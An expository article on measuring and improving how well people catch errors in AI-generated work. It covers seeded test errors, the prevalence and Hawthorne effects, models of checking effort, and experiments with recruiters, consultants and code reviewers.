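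The best remedy is for the firm to collect natural errors that the AI system made in past reports and plant them in new drafts of similar length. It can then ask people outside the trial to tell the planted errors from fresh natural ones. If they do better than chance, the seeds need more work. Even a good collection will lack the errors that nobody has found, which are likely to be the hardest to catch, so specialists should also audit a random sample of approved, unseeded drafts from both groups, without knowing which group each came from.

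### Reviewers who recognize or discuss seeds

Small oddities can reveal that a case is seeded. Houston's analysts recognized nearly 6% of test cases as tests overall, but 11% in drug analysis. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer. Two analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same sample and noticed that their results were almost identical. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar," although she had never examined it before.

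Reviewers could recognize a seeded error in an AI draft by a sentence that doesn't match the system's style, an unusual edit history or the same mistake on two colleagues' screens. To prevent this, the firm can have the AI system write the wrong passage, strip the edit history and use each seed only once per team. For airport screening, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large library of items representative of those that screeners have to find.

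Houston gives analysts a gift card for correctly reporting a test case and charges them a dollar for wrongly reporting a real one. Analysts must give their reasons either way, and the quality staff use these to improve later tests. However, the reward made analysts more alert to the programme. A trial could instead wait until after the last draft to ask reviewers what they suspected was seeded, then report the catch rate with and without the seeds they recognized. At Houston's overall recognition rate, the difference would be small. If reviewers caught 80% of seeds, including 6% they had recognized as tests, the catch rate on the rest would be about 79%.

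### Rare errors and the prevalence effect

Seeding also makes errors more common, which can make people better at finding them. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this effect, known as the prevalence effect, in 2005 with simulated baggage images. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

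People who rarely find anything may stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before they report a target, or stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to mind wandering.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one improved the detection of rare targets. That remedy, short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the benefit of such a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

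Scattering planted targets through the work has a similar effect. In one of four experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Planted targets raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%, and detection of the other targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that was never planted. A firm that plants only wrong figures might therefore make reviewers better at finding wrong figures without helping them notice a missing warning.

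When Chen and Howe raised prevalence from 4% to 44%, both hits and false alarms appeared to rise, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. All these experiments involved searching images, and the increases in prevalence were much larger than a trial of AI review would need. They show the likely direction of the distortion, but not its size for people reading reports.

#### Checking effort as a choice

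A reviewer might also check less simply because errors are rare and time is costly. Lijo models this choice. A draft is wrong with probability *q*. If it contains an error, a reviewer who checks for *V* minutes finds it with probability 1 − *e*^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. A caught error costs *R* minutes to repair and an escape costs *C* minutes later. The reviewer who minimizes total time should not check at all if *q* is below

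*q*† = κ / (*C* − *R*),

and should otherwise check for κ ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes. The escape rate then equals *q*†, whatever the AI's error rate.

With Lijo's illustrative values of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 if it escapes review, the threshold is 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the best checking time is 12.3 minutes and reviewers catch 92% of errors. If the AI improves and only 2% are wrong, the best checking time drops to 4.3 minutes and the catch rate to 58%. In both cases, 0.85% of all drafts are approved with an error, so the better AI saves time without making the approved work more accurate.

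Seeding errors can inflate the catch rate. If the firm plants errors in 2% of drafts when another 2% are already wrong, prevalence roughly doubles. By the same formula, a reviewer who noticed this and adjusted would check for 7.8 minutes and catch 79% of errors instead of 58%. That 21-point increase is about twice the 10-point difference the trial is designed to detect. It would affect both groups, so comparing them could still be informative, but the measured catch rate would be far too high.

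Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, and told them what checks and missed errors would cost. When the reviewers were told that 3% of the briefs were wrong but 30% were, they checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. When they were told the true rate, no wrong figures got through. This supports the prediction that too much trust reduces checking. In 96% of the reviews where Lijo varied the true error rate and stated it correctly, the AI checked either everything or nothing, rather than adjusting smoothly as the formula predicts. Whether people adjust gradually is an open question.

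#### Keeping seeding from changing the work

Seeding rarely would remedy this, but at a rate of 0.5%, the trial's 570 seeds per group would require 114,000 drafts per group. The firm would need fewer drafts if it randomly assigned reviewers to different seeding rates, such as 1%, 2% and 4%. If the catch rate rises with the seeding rate, the firm can extrapolate to estimate the catch rate with no seeds, although the estimate will be uncertain. It can also give some reviewers no seeds and use the blind audit to compare how many natural errors escape in each group. The seeds should include different kinds of error in roughly their natural proportions.

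Telling reviewers about each seed they miss also trains them. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, people who received feedback on planted targets found 75.1% of the real ones, compared with 68.0% for those who did not. Planting targets helped even without feedback, which suggests that the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common. A trial that measures ordinary performance should withhold individual results until the end, and the software should respond to a caught seed exactly as it would to a caught natural error. A firm that wants to use seeding as training can randomize feedback and measure its effect.

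### Estimating the errors nobody found

Seeds can also be used to estimate how many natural errors escaped. Suppose a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeds and also finds 24 natural errors. If natural errors are as easy to catch as seeds, those 24 are about 80% of the total. The estimated total is 24 / 0.8 = 30, so an estimated 6 escaped. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by releasing marked fish and seeing what share they catch again.

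Chance makes the estimate imprecise. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeds, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 90%, which would put the total number of natural errors between 27 and 36. Unrealistic seeds can distort the estimate more. If the reviewer catches only 60% of natural errors, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40, and 16 escaped instead of 6. More seeds would narrow the range but not correct this bias.

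A firm can also estimate how many errors reviewers miss without seeding any, by having two reviewers check the same drafts independently and comparing what they find. Suppose one finds 24 natural errors, the other finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists. The first reviewer has found 16 of the second reviewer's 20 errors, or 80%. If the first reviewer also catches 80% of all errors, the drafts contain 24 / 0.8 = 30. Together the two reviewers have found 28, so 2 remain.

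The calculation is right only if one reviewer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it, but usually some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are 40 errors, 10 of which neither reviewer could recognize. The two lists would be the same as if there were only 30 errors, so the estimate would still be 30. Shared blind spots make the overlap between the lists too large and the estimated total too low, so the firm should treat the estimate as a minimum.

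Reviewers often share blind spots. Chen and Howe cite Wolfe's finding that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. Kumar and colleagues found that all five AI models missed the bugs in 19 of their 150 code changes, and that combining two models did not help. Giving both reviewers the same seeds can reveal shared blind spots. If each reviewer catches 80% of 50 seeds and their misses are independent, about 2 seeds should be missed by both, so 8 shared misses would show heavy overlap.

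### Consent and harm

Seeding deceives the people under test and takes up their time. If each seeded error takes ten minutes to deal with, 570 of them take 95 hours. Researchers who seeded errors without permission caused a dispute over the Linux operating system.

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used invented identities to send deliberately flawed patches, or proposed code changes, to the developers who maintain the Linux kernel. They wanted to show that someone could get vulnerabilities into open-source software by disguising them as small improvements. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university counts four patches, one of which turned out to be valid, and says none got past review. An account quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits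 Good Faith* gives the number as five.

The conflict broke out in April 2021, when the same group sent more patches, which were poor but submitted in good faith. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, reverted 68 earlier patches from university addresses and blocked new ones by default, according to HotHardware's *University Of Minnesota Apologizes To Unwavering Linux Community Over Kernel Kerfuffle*. Eighty-five developers checked the university's past contributions. The researchers withdrew their paper.

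Readers commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) argued over the ethics of sending bad patches to Linux developers as an experiment. One of them, among four researchers who had complained to the conference due to publish the paper, wrote that wasted time is a harm and that such a study needs informed consent or, in rare cases, close supervision by an independent committee. Another thought it excessive to compare a few bad patches with medical experiments, and pointed out that employers send staff fake phishing emails without asking each of them. A third replied that senior managers authorize those tests and that employees have accepted monitoring as a condition of their job, neither of which was true of the Linux developers.

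In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers explained that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the patches. They apologized unconditionally for a "breach of the shared trust" and acknowledged that they should have found a way to consult the community.

An employer can solve much of this problem by announcing the programme without revealing which cases are seeded. Houston's analysts know that test cases exist but not which ones they are. The accounting firm could tell its reviewers that seeding will take place over the next six months, agree with them on a limit to the extra work and explain the results afterwards. The drawback is that people who know about a test may check more carefully. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accepts some deception of this kind. *Human review*,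 part of the ICO's audit guidance, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether their involvement is meaningful.

Reviewers also need to know how their scores will be used. Someone who catches 16 of 20 seeded errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 56% to 94%, a range too wide to justify disciplining anyone.

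## Effects of knowing one is being tested

An employer that announces a seeding programme avoids deceiving its reviewers, but they may then check more carefully than usual. Such a change in behaviour, caused by knowing that one is being observed or studied, is called the *Hawthorne effect*. If the effect is large, reviewers will catch a larger share of errors in an announced trial than on ordinary days.

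### The factory experiments

The Hawthorne effect is named after Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago, which made telephone equipment. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled relays and wound coils, to find out whether better light raised output. According to later textbooks, output rose after every change, even when the engineers made the light worse, because the workers were responding to the attention. Nobody had formally analysed the data, and most historians thought they no longer existed.

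Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the records of the lighting experiments in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Every lighting change took effect on a Monday. Output rose on those Mondays, but it rose just as much on Mondays without a change, because Saturday output was always very low. It also rose in two rooms that had dropped out of the experiment. Output was 3% to 4% higher while experiments were running than before they began, but this difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month. Levitt and List call the patterns described in the textbooks "entirely fictional," but they see weak evidence of a subtle effect, because the workers responded slightly more to artificial light, which the engineers controlled and announced, than to daylight.

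McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies that measured the effect directly, nearly all in the health sciences. Twelve reported a statistically significant effect. In eight studies of people who were observed or knew they were being studied, the odds of the measured behaviour were on average 1.21 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.41). An increase of that size would raise a reviewer's catch rate from 80% to about 83%. But the results varied so much that McCambridge and colleagues doubt there is a single effect to measure. Its size seems to depend on the task and the setting, so an employer cannot estimate reviewers' usual catch rate by subtracting a standard amount from their rate in an announced test.

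### Hand hygiene with and without an auditor

Hospitals have measured the difference between observed and unobserved behavior most directly. Auditors check whether staff clean their hands when they should, and electronic dispensers can count each use whether or not an auditor is there.

*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) tracked auditors' movements in two hospital units for eight months. Staff used dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of sight at the same moment. The rate was 1.50 in the few minutes before an auditor arrived, so the auditors had not just happened to come at busy times. Hand cleaning inside patients' rooms did not change significantly.

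In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) had a student openly observe staff in a German intensive care unit on ten mornings. Staff cleaned their hands 3.9 times per patient per hour on those mornings and 2.6 times in the same rooms on other mornings. The student recorded them doing so on 70% of the occasions that called for it. Rahe and colleagues estimate the everyday rate at 53%, but their own counts suggest about 47%, since staff cleaned their hands a third less often on the other mornings. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded rates of 80% to 85% in the same unit over the years, so who is watching may matter too.

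*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* compared hospital staff's hand hygiene under open and hidden observers, using 3,047 pairs of observations matched by occupation, department, time and place. Compliance was 78% with open observers and 55% with hidden ones. The gap was 30 percentage points for nurses and 11 for physicians. Most of the open observers were nurses and most of the hidden ones were medical students, so part of the gap may reflect differences in how the two groups counted.

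Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues avoided that problem in *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (2022) by using the same sensors throughout. In two intensive care rooms in São Paulo, the sensors registered 70.6% compliance while a human observer was present and 40.3% at other times. But the observers had a cover story, and as far as they knew, the staff never learned about the audits. The observers were also present for at most 15 minutes a day, while the sensors ran day and night. Some of the 30-point difference may therefore come from the time of day or from having another doctor in the room.

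*The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care* (Purssell, Drey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed nine studies with generally poor methods and found that the effect of being observed on hand hygiene ranged from 4.2% to 65.3%, with a median of 35.6%. The effect was short-lived. In one study of transplant units, staff cleaned their hands 4.08 times an hour before an audit, 5.72 times during it and 3.9 times two hours after it ended.

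Behaviour can return to normal while the observers are still there. Leonard and Masatu (2006), in *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, interviewed patients of Tanzanian clinicians before and after a research team arrived. The quality of care that patients described rose by 13 percentage points when the team arrived, then fell back to about its earlier level between the 10th and 15th patient.

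Some studies find no gap between observed and unobserved performance. In *Assessing the Quality of Sick Child Care Provided by Community Health Workers*, health workers correctly managed the illnesses of 66% of the children they saw with an observer present and 68% of those they saw without an observer.

### From clean hands to caught errors

Staff already know how to clean their hands, so an auditor mainly affects whether they do it. Catching an AI error takes the ability to recognize it as well as the effort to check. Being observed should therefore help reviewers who have stopped opening the sources more than those who open them but overlook the mistake.

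Colonoscopy is a closer comparison, because the doctor has to find something that is easy to miss. Taghiakbari, Coman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Observer (Hawthorne) Effect on Adenoma Detection Rates*, studied 687 patients at one centre in Montreal. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 39.4% of patients when a research assistant documented and filmed the procedure, and in 28.3% when no assistant was there. If adenomas were equally common in both groups, the unobserved doctors missed at least 28% of the patients who had one. The researchers did not assign patients at random, but a difference remained after they adjusted for other factors. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not rise significantly.

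No published study appears to have made this comparison for people who review AI output. Trials of AI systems that point out possible growths during colonoscopy come close, but they observe the doctors in both groups. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, a review of these trials, lists the Hawthorne effect as a concern and notes that none of the trials of detection systems was blinded. Doctors who know that a trial is testing the AI may look harder when it is switched on, which would exaggerate its benefit. Observation may also make doctors more careful with or without the AI, which would leave less for the AI to find and understate its benefit. In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a broader review of medical AI, only 4.7% of the publications reported verified measures of workflow or process.

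### What an announcement changes

Suppose the accounting firm from the earlier example tells its reviewers that it will plant errors in some of the drafts they check this quarter, and shows them a few sample errors. The reviewers learn that someone will grade their work, that errors will be more common than usual, and what the errors may look like. Each of these pieces of information can change the catch rate.

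Being graded should help reviewers catch more errors, because they take more time and open more sources. False alarms need not increase, since a reviewer who looks up a suspicious figure can also find that it is right. In the hospital and clinic studies, the extra effort faded within hours or after a dozen or so patients. It might last longer with seeded errors, because reviewers can't tell when the test is over. However, reviewers who know that software removes every seeded error they miss may start to assume that a suspicious figure is only a test and take less care, believing no client is at risk.

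Expecting more errors should raise both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, because reviewers check for longer and flag on weaker suspicion. In Lijo's model of checking effort, the announcement could have this effect before the firm plants any errors, because the rise from 58% to 79% in the earlier example comes from the reviewer's belief that errors have become twice as common. This belief should weaken over some weeks as the reviewer keeps finding fewer errors than expected, unless the firm keeps planting errors that confirm it.

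Reviewers who know what to look for catch more errors of the kinds shown in the examples. They may catch no more of other kinds, or even fewer if they stop looking for them. This change probably lasts longest, since a reviewer who has learned to watch for year-to-date totals in place of quarterly ones can keep doing so after the trial. Knowing what to look for also makes it easier to perform well for the test. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* that people react most to a camera when they know what the researchers are measuring.

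### A two-by-two trial

The firm can measure how much the announcement and the seeded errors each change reviewers' work by randomly assigning offices to four groups. Two groups receive seeded errors and two do not. In each pair, the firm tells one group in advance that its drafts may contain seeded errors. It says "may" so that the announcement is also true for the group that receives it but gets no seeded errors.

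The firm's main outcome is the catch rate on natural errors, because two of the groups have no seeded ones. The firm keeps each AI draft and the version the reviewer approved. Specialists who don't know which group each document came from check both versions against the sources. An error counts as caught if it is in the draft but not in the approved version. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Natural errors caught | Seeds caught |
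|---|---|---|
| No seeds, no announcement | 60% | – |
| No seeds, announcement | 70% | – |
| Seeds, no announcement | 66% | 77% |
| Seeds, announcement | 74% | 85% |

With neither seeds nor an announcement, as on ordinary days, reviewers catch 60% of natural errors. The announcement alone adds 10 points, the effect of expecting a test, and unannounced seeds add 6, the effect of meeting errors more often. Together they add 14 points instead of 16, perhaps because reviewers who already expect errors learn less from finding them.

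A firm that ran only an announced seeded trial would have reported a catch rate of 85%, which is 25 points above the ordinary rate of 60%. Eleven of those points arise because the seeds are easier to catch than natural errors (85% against 74% in the same group), and the other 14 because the trial changed how people worked. More realistic seeds would reduce only the 11-point difference.

The announcement's 10-point effect still combines the effects of grading, expectations and knowledge of the errors. The firm can separate these by varying what it tells people. If it gives every group the same accurate estimate of how many drafts will be wrong, including those with seeded errors, expectations should differ less between the announced and unannounced groups. If it shows examples to only some of the announced offices, comparing them with the other announced offices shows what the examples add.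 A rise in both catches and false alarms suggests greater suspicion, while a rise in catches alone suggests better checking.

Keeping the unannounced groups unaware may be difficult. Hospital staff interviewed for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs* said that nurses who spotted an auditor warned their colleagues, "Oh, they're out there observing. Wash your hands." Student auditors went unnoticed for about a month. Assigning whole offices to one group limits such warnings, and a short trial leaves less time for them. If the firm has already told all staff that it sometimes runs tests, as consent may require, staff in the unannounced groups will still know that a test is possible, so the trial will understate the effect of announcing one.

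The larger obstacle is the cost of auditing enough drafts. To detect a rise from 60% to 70% with the usual 80% power, each group needs about 350 natural errors. If 2% of drafts are wrong, specialists have to audit about 17,600 drafts per group, even before allowing for differences between reviewers and offices. Distinguishing a combined effect of 14 points from one of 16 would take about 17,000 natural errors per group, which is out of reach. A firm on a smaller budget could drop the two middle groups and compare ordinary work with announced seeding, which would measure the total effect but not separate its causes. Detecting the 14-point difference would take about 173 natural errors, or 8,650 drafts, per group.

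### The case for permanent seeding

If people work better when they expect a test, an employer might want them to expect one all the time. Airports already use seeded images partly for this reason. When seeding is permanent and announced, the effect that distorts a trial becomes a benefit, and reviewers don't return to old habits as hospital staff do when the auditor leaves.

Repeated scrutiny may have lasting effects. Leonard and Masatu (2017), in *Changing health care provider performance through measurement*, measured how well 96 clinicians followed protocols over ten weeks. The clinicians' care improved, and the improvement was still visible up to 18 months later without extra training, equipment or pay. But the programme also included information and encouragement, so scrutiny may not account for all of the improvement. At the German hospital, years of audits and feedback had not prevented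 the gap between observed and unobserved mornings. Rahe and colleagues conclude that monitoring has to be continuous, but concede that convincing data on its long-term benefits are lacking.

Lijo's model gives another reason to prefer reviewers who are somewhat too suspicious. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who believes 4% are wrong wastes about one minute per draft, after counting the time saved by catching more errors, while one who believes 1% are wrong wastes about a minute and a half. Handling the seeded errors also takes time, so permanent seeding is worthwhile only if catching more real errors saves enough time to make up for both the handling and the excess suspicion.

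Reviewers might also get used to being tested. In six of the studies that Herath and colleagues reviewed, people grew more comfortable with a camera and reacted to it less the longer they spent in front of it. Seeded errors may be harder to ignore than a camera because reviewers have to keep finding them, but nobody seems to have tested this with AI output.

If the firm keeps seeding errors, the 74% in the invented example is the right catch rate for natural errors, because it describes how the firm now works. It doesn't apply to an office without seeds, or to the same office after the programme ends. Out of 1,000 natural errors, reviewers would miss 260 with seeding and 400 without it. The firm can find out whether the benefit lasts by leaving a few randomly chosen offices unseeded and repeating the audit every year.

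## Experiments with professionals checking AI work

No employer has published a trial like the accounting firm's, but researchers have asked recruiters, managers, teachers, business researchers and programmers to check work that came from AI, or that they believed came from AI. Researchers have also run similar experiments with physicians, using invented patients. Most participants in these experiments knew they were in a study, and being observed may have raised their catch rates (the Hawthorne effect).

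### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether a better AI can lead the people who check it to make worse decisions. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, then at Harvard Business School, hired 181 freelance recruiters for an hour each to screen 44 applicants for a software job. The recruiters decided whether to offer each applicant an interview, and the instructions told them to judge mathematical ability alone. The applications described real people who had taken a maths test in an international survey of adult skills, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters clicked buttons to reveal parts of each application, so the software could record what they opened and how long they took. They earned their usual rate, about $40 an hour on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. The job advertisement described ordinary work for a large client and did not mention a study.

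Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three received a recommendation on each applicant from an algorithm, which was right about 75% of the time in one group, about 85% in another and almost always in the third. Software engineers had built the 75% and 85% algorithms to predict maths ability from the same survey, so their errors were natural rather than seeded. The near-perfect algorithm just reported the right answer.

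Recruiters read in their instructions how accurate their algorithm was. They judged four applicants without AI and then eight with it, and learned after each decision whether they had been right. The results cover the remaining 32 applicants, for whom recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

#### Why better AI might reduce accuracy

Dell'Acqua's model, like Lijo's, treats checking as a cost that people bear only when it is likely to pay off. The AI gives each applicant a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* describes how precise the AI is. Suitable applicants' scores follow the density *as*^(*a*−1), which puts more of them near 1 as *a* rises. Unsuitable applicants' scores are the mirror image. If half of all applicants are suitable, the chance that an applicant with score *s* is suitable equals

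*s*^(*a*−1) / [*s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)].

When *a* is 1, the chance is always one half, so the score is useless. As *a* grows, the chance gets close to 0 or 1 for most applicants.

The recruiter can follow the score or check the application. Checking always reveals the truth, but it has a cost *C*, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. It is therefore worthwhile only when the chance that the applicant is suitable is between *C* and 1 − *C*. A more precise AI moves more applicants outside that range, so the recruiter stops checking them and misses the AI's few errors among them.

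The table works this through for a checking cost of 0.1.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Applicants the recruiter checks | Accuracy of recruiter and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 98.4% |
| 95% | 16% | 99.1% |

Combined accuracy falls, then rises again because a very precise AI leaves few errors to catch. The drop is small in this example, even though the recruiter checks far fewer applicants.

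All of this assumes that effort always finds the right answer. Under that assumption, a recruiter with an AI can never do worse than the AI alone, because the recruiter either follows the AI or gets the answer right. Distrusting the AI can't hurt accuracy either, which Dell'Acqua proves as a separate theorem. He describes perfect checking as a simplification and expects the same tension to arise when effort only improves accuracy. But recruiters without AI were right only 72.3% of the time, so a recruiter checking an 85% accurate AI was comparing its judgement with a less reliable one.

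#### Time, agreement and accuracy

The table shows the results, adjusted for differences between recruiters and applicants.

| Accuracy of the AI | Decisions that followed the AI | Seconds per applicant | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53.1% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 73.9% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 84.9% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each applicant than those with the 85% AI. They also followed their AI much less often. But they didn't open significantly more of each application. Every group clicked between eight and nine times per applicant, so the extra time may have gone into weighing the AI's recommendation against their own judgment.

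The effect on accuracy is much weaker. The recruiters with the worse AI made one percentage point more correct decisions, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.52). The paper's claim that they performed better relies on another measure, which also counts how confident recruiters were. It runs from 1 (always wrong and extremely confident) to 10 (always right and extremely confident). The group with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher on this scale (*p* = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments). Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance.

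The paper also attributes the result to experienced recruiters. They gained 3.1 percentage points in accuracy from the 75% AI, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters, but the margins of error are too wide to establish that the two groups differed.

#### Collins's objection

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same tables. Jason Collins calculates accuracies of 72.3% without AI, 75.4% with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% AI, and all three match the paper. The recruiters with the 75% AI therefore added almost nothing to it. Those with the 85% AI would have scored over ten points higher by accepting every recommendation. In Collins's view they were not asleep enough. (One sentence in the post attributes the 85% figure to the "bad AI", an evident slip that doesn't affect the argument.)

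The paper does not report a catch rate, but one can be estimated from its averages. The 85%-accurate AI gets 15 of every 100 recommendations wrong. Recruiters followed it 73.9% of the time and were right 74.4% of the time, so they must have corrected about 8 of the 15 errors and overturned about 18 of the 85 correct recommendations. That is a catch rate of about 52% and a false alarm rate of about 22%. At those rates, review improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 29% of the time, and this one was wrong 15% of the time.

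These figures are rough. The same arithmetic gives recruiters with the 75% AI a catch rate of about 95%, which is hard to believe for people who misjudge more than a quarter of applicants on their own. The results for the near-perfect AI don't depend on this arithmetic. Recruiters knew it was right in more than 99% of cases and had money at stake, but they still rejected 15% of its recommendations, nearly always wrongly.

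Too little effort can't explain this pattern, because the recruiters with the 85% AI could have scored higher by accepting all of its recommendations. They seem to have overestimated their own judgement. The experiment supports the idea that people spend less time checking a better AI, but not the stronger claim that they make worse decisions as a result. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, reports that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with no AI. In the paper they did about two points better, though that difference may also be chance.

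Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, and points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Recruiters were told that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some." They may have reacted to the wording. The practice round probably didn't correct any false impression, because it had only eight applicants, and the two algorithms would be right about 6.8 and 6 times on average.

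Collins recommends removing people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That makes sense if the task is that simple, but this experiment made it simpler than most hiring by telling recruiters to ignore everything except maths. A recruiter who knows that the job has changed, or who notices a forged certificate, has a better reason to overrule the AI than a hunch about a candidate's maths.

### Stronger models and the people who use them

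If people overrule good advice this often, a stronger model may not lead to better finished work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested this with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, randomly gave each person one of 13 language models or none. Their tasks came from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendor contracts, and took 26 minutes on average. Experienced peers graded the results out of seven, and a grade of five or more raised the pay from $15 to $30.

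Access to any of the models raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91. The models' own output improved steadily with the computing power used to train them, but the work people produced with their help did not. Merali concludes that users limit what the models can achieve because they aim for a fixed standard instead of getting the most out of the tool.

Each year of progress in the models did cut the time per task by about 8%. Similarly, in Lijo's model of checking effort, a better AI saves time without making the approved work more accurate. But with an average grade of 3.91, many people missed a bonus worth as much as their basic pay, so they may have been unable to tell good work from mediocre work rather than content to stop early. Merali did not plant errors, so the trial has no catch rate, and the grades are not enough to tell whether people spoiled correct passages, kept wrong ones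 or asked the models poor questions.

Human involvement doesn't always cancel the gains. In Merali (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or none. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations and their speed by 12.3%. Translators may keep more of a model's text than consultants do, or be better at recognizing a good draft, but neither trial tested why the results differ.

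### Pointing reviewers to possible errors

Software might show reviewers which parts of an AI draft deserve their attention if they cannot tell for themselves. The consulting firm Accenture and researchers at MIT tested this with 140 (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*) of Accenture's business researchers. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, is the research team's own account. Each participant had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They could consult any source and use as much or as little of the ChatGPT text they were given as they liked.

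The researchers randomly assigned participants to three versions of the text. The first had no highlighting. The second marked possible errors in orange and listed information that ChatGPT had left out in blue below the text. The third also highlighted statements that were probably correct in purple. Participants knew what the colours meant and believed they were trying out a tool Accenture might develop. People had done part of the highlighting, so the experiment shows what a fairly good tool could achieve rather than what software could do at the time. The researchers also planted some errors and left them unhighlighted.

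Participants without highlighting missed 31% more errors in one task and 10% more in the other. These figures are relative, so they don't show what share of the errors either group caught. In the first task, for example, participants without highlighting might have missed about 52% of the errors compared with 40% for those with it, or about 13% compared with 10%.

The results for omissions were clearer. Participants found 17% of them without highlighting, 54% with errors and omissions marked, and 48% with all three colours. Even with the blue list, which largely identified the omissions for them, participants missed about half.

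Highlighting only errors and omissions did not significantly increase the time people took. Also highlighting correct statements in purple increased it by 43% in one task and 61% in the other compared with no highlighting, and brought no clear benefit. This suggests that a reviewing tool should mark only what needs attention.

Highlighting did not make people feel more aware of the kinds of error to look for. Renée Gosline, the MIT researcher who led the study, sees this as a sign of overconfidence, according to Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*. It could equally mean that participants had learned little they could use without the highlighting. Their summaries were also 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, perhaps because they trusted it too much or because they sensibly chose not to rewrite adequate sentences.

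#### Code review with an AI's comments

The article does not give a separate catch rate for unhighlighted errors, so it is unclear whether marking some errors makes people look harder for others or stop looking. An experiment with software developers suggests they stop looking. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, including logic bugs, duplicated code and documentation that did not match what the program did. Twenty-nine developers completed 72 reviews. They reviewed some programs without help, some with a review written by ChatGPT, and some with a list of every planted problem, which the researchers falsely presented as an AI's work.

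Developers who had an AI review mostly looked at the lines it mentioned, while those who worked alone commented on much more varied parts of the code. With ChatGPT's review, they reported more minor problems than they did unaided, but the number of serious ones did not rise. They kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT raised. Many of these were probably real problems, so 89% is not the rate at which developers accepted its errors. Even developers given the complete list of problems saved no time, because they had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code.

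The experiment is small, and it used GPT-4, which is far behind current models. But a reviewer who checks only what the AI flags won't find the defects it misses, and newer AI reviewers still miss many. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested eight of them on known defects in real software, giving them the whole project as context, and the best found about a third. Google's Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1%.

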